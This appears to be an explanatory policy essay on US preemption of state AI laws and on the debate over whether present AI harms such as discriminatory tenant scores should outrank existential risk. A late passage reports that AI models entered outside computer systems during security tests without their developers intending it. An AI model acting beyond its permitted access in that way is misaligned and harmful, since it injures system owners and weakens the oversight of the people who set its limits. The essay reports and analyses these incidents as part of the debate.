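In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate struck the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. By December, Republicans were considering putting another moratorium in a defence bill, and the sponsors of the AI Civil Rights Act condemned the idea at its relaunch. Whitford (2025) reports in *US Democrats condemn state regulation preemption at AI civil rights bill relaunch* that their own bill would set a minimum standard for states to build on. A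 state could therefore set stricter rules for the tenant score than Congress did, but not looser ones.

Nine days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An order can direct lawsuits and attach conditions to funding, but overriding a state law takes a valid federal law.

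Trump argued for a single national standard in the order. He said that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states in effect regulate business beyond their borders. He also argued that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal outcomes.

The point about cost is sound, because a small developer of tenant scores might have to pay for different audits in different states, and a federal floor like the one in the AI Civil Rights Act would not prevent that. But the order did not replace state rules with a national standard, so a court victory for the task force could remove some of the developer's duties without putting others in their place. Whether the argument about false results holds depends on the product. If a score predicts missed rent accurately and the groups differ for reasons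 outside the developer's control, narrowing the gap may make the score less accurate. If the score ignores housing vouchers, counting them could make it both fairer and more accurate.

Hewitt has sided with the states, as the title of his September 2026 essay shows. This is compatible with his requests to Congress as long as any federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed. His position may make a bipartisan deal harder to reach, because businesses often want uniform rules in return for accepting federal ones. Even the 2022 privacy bill that included the anti-discrimination clause he wanted would have overridden many state privacy laws.

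State law has proved fragile too. Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closest to Hewitt's principles because it required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Only the state attorney general could enforce it, however. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado businesses and Polis had been uneasy about the original law for two years.

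Hewitt's model bill would put the FTC in charge of audits, but on 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC disputes that the commission has this power.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have looked for a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the draft they released in June. Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would leave generally applicable law and state rules for deployers in place.

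A state could therefore still regulate the landlord who uses the tenant score. Its power to order an independent audit of the company that built the score would depend on how broadly courts read "developer". On 19 November Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand. The sponsors of the AI Civil Rights Act want the same arrangement, but someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. As of early December 2026 Congress has passed neither bill, and the states remain free to legislate.

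## Who agrees, who disagrees and why

The people discussed here were arguing about the same question as Hewitt, some of them within weeks of his Senate testimony, but they were not answering him, and none of them mentions him. Several hold views he has never expressed.

### Those who put present harms first

Joy Buolamwini is a computer scientist known for "Gender Shades", a study of bias in software from leading technology companies. In a book extract from October 2023, which AIPressRoom reposted, she wrote that existential risk makes her think of the people AI systems are harming now. She calls them "excoded", such as a patient whom a hospital's triage software leaves without care. Losing access to health care, housing or work can ruin or shorten a life, so in her words "AI systems can kill us slowly". Like Harris in the passage Hewitt quoted, she applies the idea of existential danger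 to individual people. She also argued, as Hewitt has not, that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones shifts money and "legislative attention" away from people already suffering.

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender are more dismissive. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they described wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography as the real threat of AI, and the danger to humanity as imagined. They accused company labs of misdirecting regulators with "pseudoscientific research reports". Part of their case is that language models produce fluent text without understanding or reasoning, like "enormous Magic 8 Balls". If that were true, there would be little reason to fear losing control of one. The claim is harder to defend now that models can plan and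 carry out long tasks, including breaking into computer systems, but their evidence of present harm does not depend on it.

Janet Haven, director of the research institute Data & Society, is closer to Hewitt's view. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), prepared for the Senate's forum on doomsday scenarios, she accepted that catastrophe is a risk. But she called hypothetical threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable" and said they should not distract Congress from harms Americans suffer today. She contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, where politicians trying to stop proliferation had clear evidence of what the weapons do to people.

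Hodan Omaar spoke at the same forum for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank. She was also sceptical of doomsday claims, but she objected mainly to how people made them. She argued that apocalyptic and religious language gets in the way of practical discussion and good-faith work on the risks. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), she compared fear of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She thought that halting physics research over that possibility would have been misguided. But she also said that policymakers cannot know which experts are right about artificial general intelligence, and she proposed an institute to define it, test for it and prepare a response.

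Omaar and Castro (2024) wrote in *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* that most concerns about AI do not need AI-specific regulation, so Omaar would probably oppose much of the law Hewitt wants. She also did not argue that present harms should come first.

Her comparison with the collider is also weaker than it looks. Physicists could use a well-confirmed theory to put a tiny upper limit on the chance of disaster, but nobody has such a theory for advanced AI. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky making this point. Jecker and colleagues think existential risk takes attention from disadvantaged groups, but they still want people to take it seriously. They treat the lack of a theory as a reason to distrust forecasts of doom, but it is an equally good reason to distrust confident dismissals of the risk.

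### Those who resist the ranking

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan helped write the 2023 extinction statement and collect signatures for it. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (TIME, August 2023), they argued that people could sign it without believing that present harms matter less, because it compared AI only with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They also called the choice between present harms and future risks a "false dichotomy" because both have the same causes.

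One cause is that nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their designers intend. Brauner and Chan give the example of an algorithm meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending as a measure of need, and because the health system had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. This is the proxy problem Hewitt describes. The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. The Dutch tax authority, for example, replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles to be more efficient, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Brauner and Chan feared that much more capable systems, released under the same pressures, could marginalise humanity or even cause its extinction.

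Their argument about reliability covers only some present harms. A tenant score can work exactly as a landlord wants and still shut out people with housing vouchers. Haven made the general point to senators that a system can be perfectly aligned with a bad purpose. Weak accountability is a better link between the two concerns, because it lets companies release harmful products whether or not the products work as intended.

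The philosopher Seth Lazar defends looking ahead for a different reason. In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argued for "anticipatory ethics", or identifying the moral problems of a technology early enough to change it. He wrote that algorithmic discrimination, one of his examples, has so far done less harm than a reader of the research might have feared, because researchers exposed the biases early and opposed the worst systems.

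This makes Hewitt's own subject an argument for studying future harms. But Lazar gave no figures for how much harm researchers prevented, and early warnings have not always been enough. Pymetrics tried to remove bias from every hiring model it built, but large disparities remained for some jobs.

Lazar also criticised much of the theory of existential risk for predicting extinction from the properties of a superintelligent system alone, without considering the world around it. He prefers to ask which dangers would follow if plausible extensions of today's systems gained a particular ability. Hewitt's elections statement follows this method, since he took a real robocall campaign and asked what cloned voices would add to it.

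### Certainty, irreversibility and justice

The simplest reason to put present harms first is that they are certain. Police have arrested the wrong people after false facial recognition matches, whereas no AI system has come close to killing everyone. But a law against a certain harm may still do little to reduce it, for example if it requires notices that applicants ignore or audits that nobody reads. Governments also routinely spend money on dangers that may never arrive, such as a new pandemic.

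On the other side, people who worry about extinction stress that it would be irreversible. A court can compensate someone for a wrongful arrest, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that killed everyone. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, object that people often extend this argument by multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by countless future generations, so that no present injustice can outweigh it. They add that the 1 percent is usually an opinion collected in a survey, since nobody can observe how often extinction happens.

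Their objection works against arguments that depend on future generations, but it is weaker against Brauner and Chan, who were worried about the coming decades and people alive now. Harms short of extinction can also be irreversible, since a patient who dies after software denies her care cannot be compensated. The difference between her death and extinction is scale, so the likelihood of extinction still matters.

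In an invented example, a government can afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. An audit programme would certainly prevent 1,000 injuries a year. A safety programme would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a tenth. The catastrophe would harm 10 million people and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, so without the programme it would harm an average of 10,000 people a year. The programme would therefore spare an average of 1,000 people a year, as many as the audits.

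If the yearly chance is one in 100, the safety programme spares 10,000 people and is ten times better than the audits. If it is one in 100,000, the programme spares ten people and is a hundred times worse. The assumption that the programme cuts the chance by a tenth matters just as much and is hard to check. The catastrophe will probably not happen in any given decade, with or without the programme, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence of whether the money was well spent.

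Expert opinion gives little support for treating the probability as negligible, though it does not settle what the probability is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found an average estimate of 21.5 percent for the likelihood of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities between 2025 and 2030. Spread evenly, that is about 4 percent a year, or forty times the chance in the example. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a catastrophe in the survey need not harm 10 million people. The experts' estimates are also judgements about events without precedent.

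Suppose that the audits would prevent 1,000 wrongful arrests, most of them in Black neighbourhoods where police use faulty software. The sum stays the same, because it counts injuries regardless of who caused them or who keeps suffering them. Yet the police owe a remedy to people they wrongly arrest, however likely a catastrophe is, while nobody owes one to people injured by lightning. Loi and colleagues similarly say that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of basic rights. This argument suits Hewitt best, since he asks mainly for legal rights and remedies.

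But this does not mean that spending on preventing catastrophe has to wait. The police can compensate people and stop using the software without taking money from the safety programme. If both programmes shared one budget, it would be hard to justify putting the arrests first regardless of how likely a catastrophe was. If the yearly chance were one in ten, the safety programme would spare 100,000 people a year, some of them in the same neighbourhoods. People harmed in a catastrophe could also have a claim of justice against a company that knowingly took the risk.

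### Whether one concern crowds out the other

Buolamwini, Hanna and Bender suggest that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Lazar replied that advocates for one cause can help or hurt another, and that only evidence can show which happens. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine each step of the distraction argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. One step is that warnings of extinction increase hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction. They add that even if the warnings did attract money, this would not necessarily distract anyone from present harms.

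Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

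The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

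This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people stop caring about bias. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage. It is weaker still about Congress, because a survey participant can rate both dangers highly, while a committee with time for one more hearing has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation as open questions.

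The available evidence does not suggest that extinction dominated legislators' time. The Senate AI Working Group held nine forums in 2023. One covered doomsday scenarios, while others covered the workforce, elections, and privacy and liability. Loi and colleagues point to influence behind the scenes, noting that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, placed a policy fellow with Senator Heinrich in 2022, before Heinrich helped run the forums. That is evidence of access, but the senators' roadmap put no binding duties on companies to prevent either discrimination or extinction.

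The funding evidence is also inconclusive. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work that included addressing present harms. Funding for one cause takes money from the other only if the donors would otherwise have supported that other cause.

Attention to present harms may even increase attention to speculative risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise public concern about AI more than messages about extinction do. Campaigners who care most about extinction may therefore have a practical reason to talk about the harms Hewitt describes.

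### Whether "speculative" still fits

In 2023 Haven used a machine that finds and attacks weaknesses in critical infrastructure as an example of a thought experiment. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside computer systems during security tests, which the companies had not intended. These incidents were much smaller than Haven's example, but they showed that models could find and exploit weaknesses in systems outside the tests.

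The argument for existential risk requires that AI systems act outside the limits people set, become too capable for people to stop, and then do permanent harm to humanity as a whole. The incidents are evidence for the first of these steps. They do not show that people are about to lose control for good, and extinction remains a forecast. It is still reasonable to call the worst outcome speculative, but misleading to call the whole subject speculative, because some of the behaviour people warned about has now happened.

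The incidents also make the two kinds of risk harder to separate. When a model enters a company's system without permission, the company suffers a present harm. The break-in is also a precedent of the kind Hewitt used in his elections statement. But going from a break-in to human extinction is a much larger inference than his from robocalls to cloned voices, so the later steps in that argument need their own evidence.

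### Where the camps meet

People on both sides want companies to test AI systems and be held accountable for the results. Haven told the senators that testing rules written for present harms would also help reveal new dangers, and said researchers had learned of the risk of chemical weapons by testing what models could do. Her principles, including protection from discrimination and a human alternative to automated systems, came largely from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Hewitt said at Brookings that his organisation had been "at the table" for the Blueprint's launch. Brauner and Chan also asked for independent audits and human oversight of critical decisions.

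The audits would differ. An auditor looking for discrimination compares results between groups of people, while one looking for dangerous capabilities might test whether a model can break into a network. Hewitt's proposals concern decisions about things such as homes, loans and jobs, so they would hardly apply to a security test inside an AI company. A law for the most powerful models could, in turn, miss a small firm that sells tenant scores. The two approaches overlap mostly in legal provisions, such as an outside auditor's right to inspect a system and a company's liability if it ignores the findings.

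*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make other threats to humanity worse. Loi and colleagues suggest that human rights violations, for example, could weaken democracy and leave countries less able to cooperate against a global danger. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much a fairer hiring or lending system would reduce existential risk.

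In 2024 Hewitt joined the Homeland Security AI board, where he worked directly with people who had signed the extinction statement, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Its 22 members were to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as energy and transport, according to The Record's *DHS announces AI safety board with OpenAI founder*. After the first meeting, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said the board's discussion had presented civil rights as "part and parcel of safety", as reported in GovCIO Media's *DHS AI Board Sees Civil Rights as ‘Part and Parcel’*. His summary does not mean that the members agreed on priorities. Hewitt later said he did not mean to "denigrate" the executives, though he thought companies had too much influence on the board.

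Both camps have opposed federal preemption of state AI laws. In June 2025 Amodei argued in the New York Times against a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws, and Hewitt has also defended the states' power to legislate. But Amodei's main concern was the danger from increasingly powerful models, while Hewitt's is civil rights, so a compromise could divide them. The draft FRONTIER Act, for example, would limit what states can require of AI developers but not of the businesses that use their products. Civil rights groups would keep some of the protections they want, while people worried about the most powerful models would have to rely more on federal rules.
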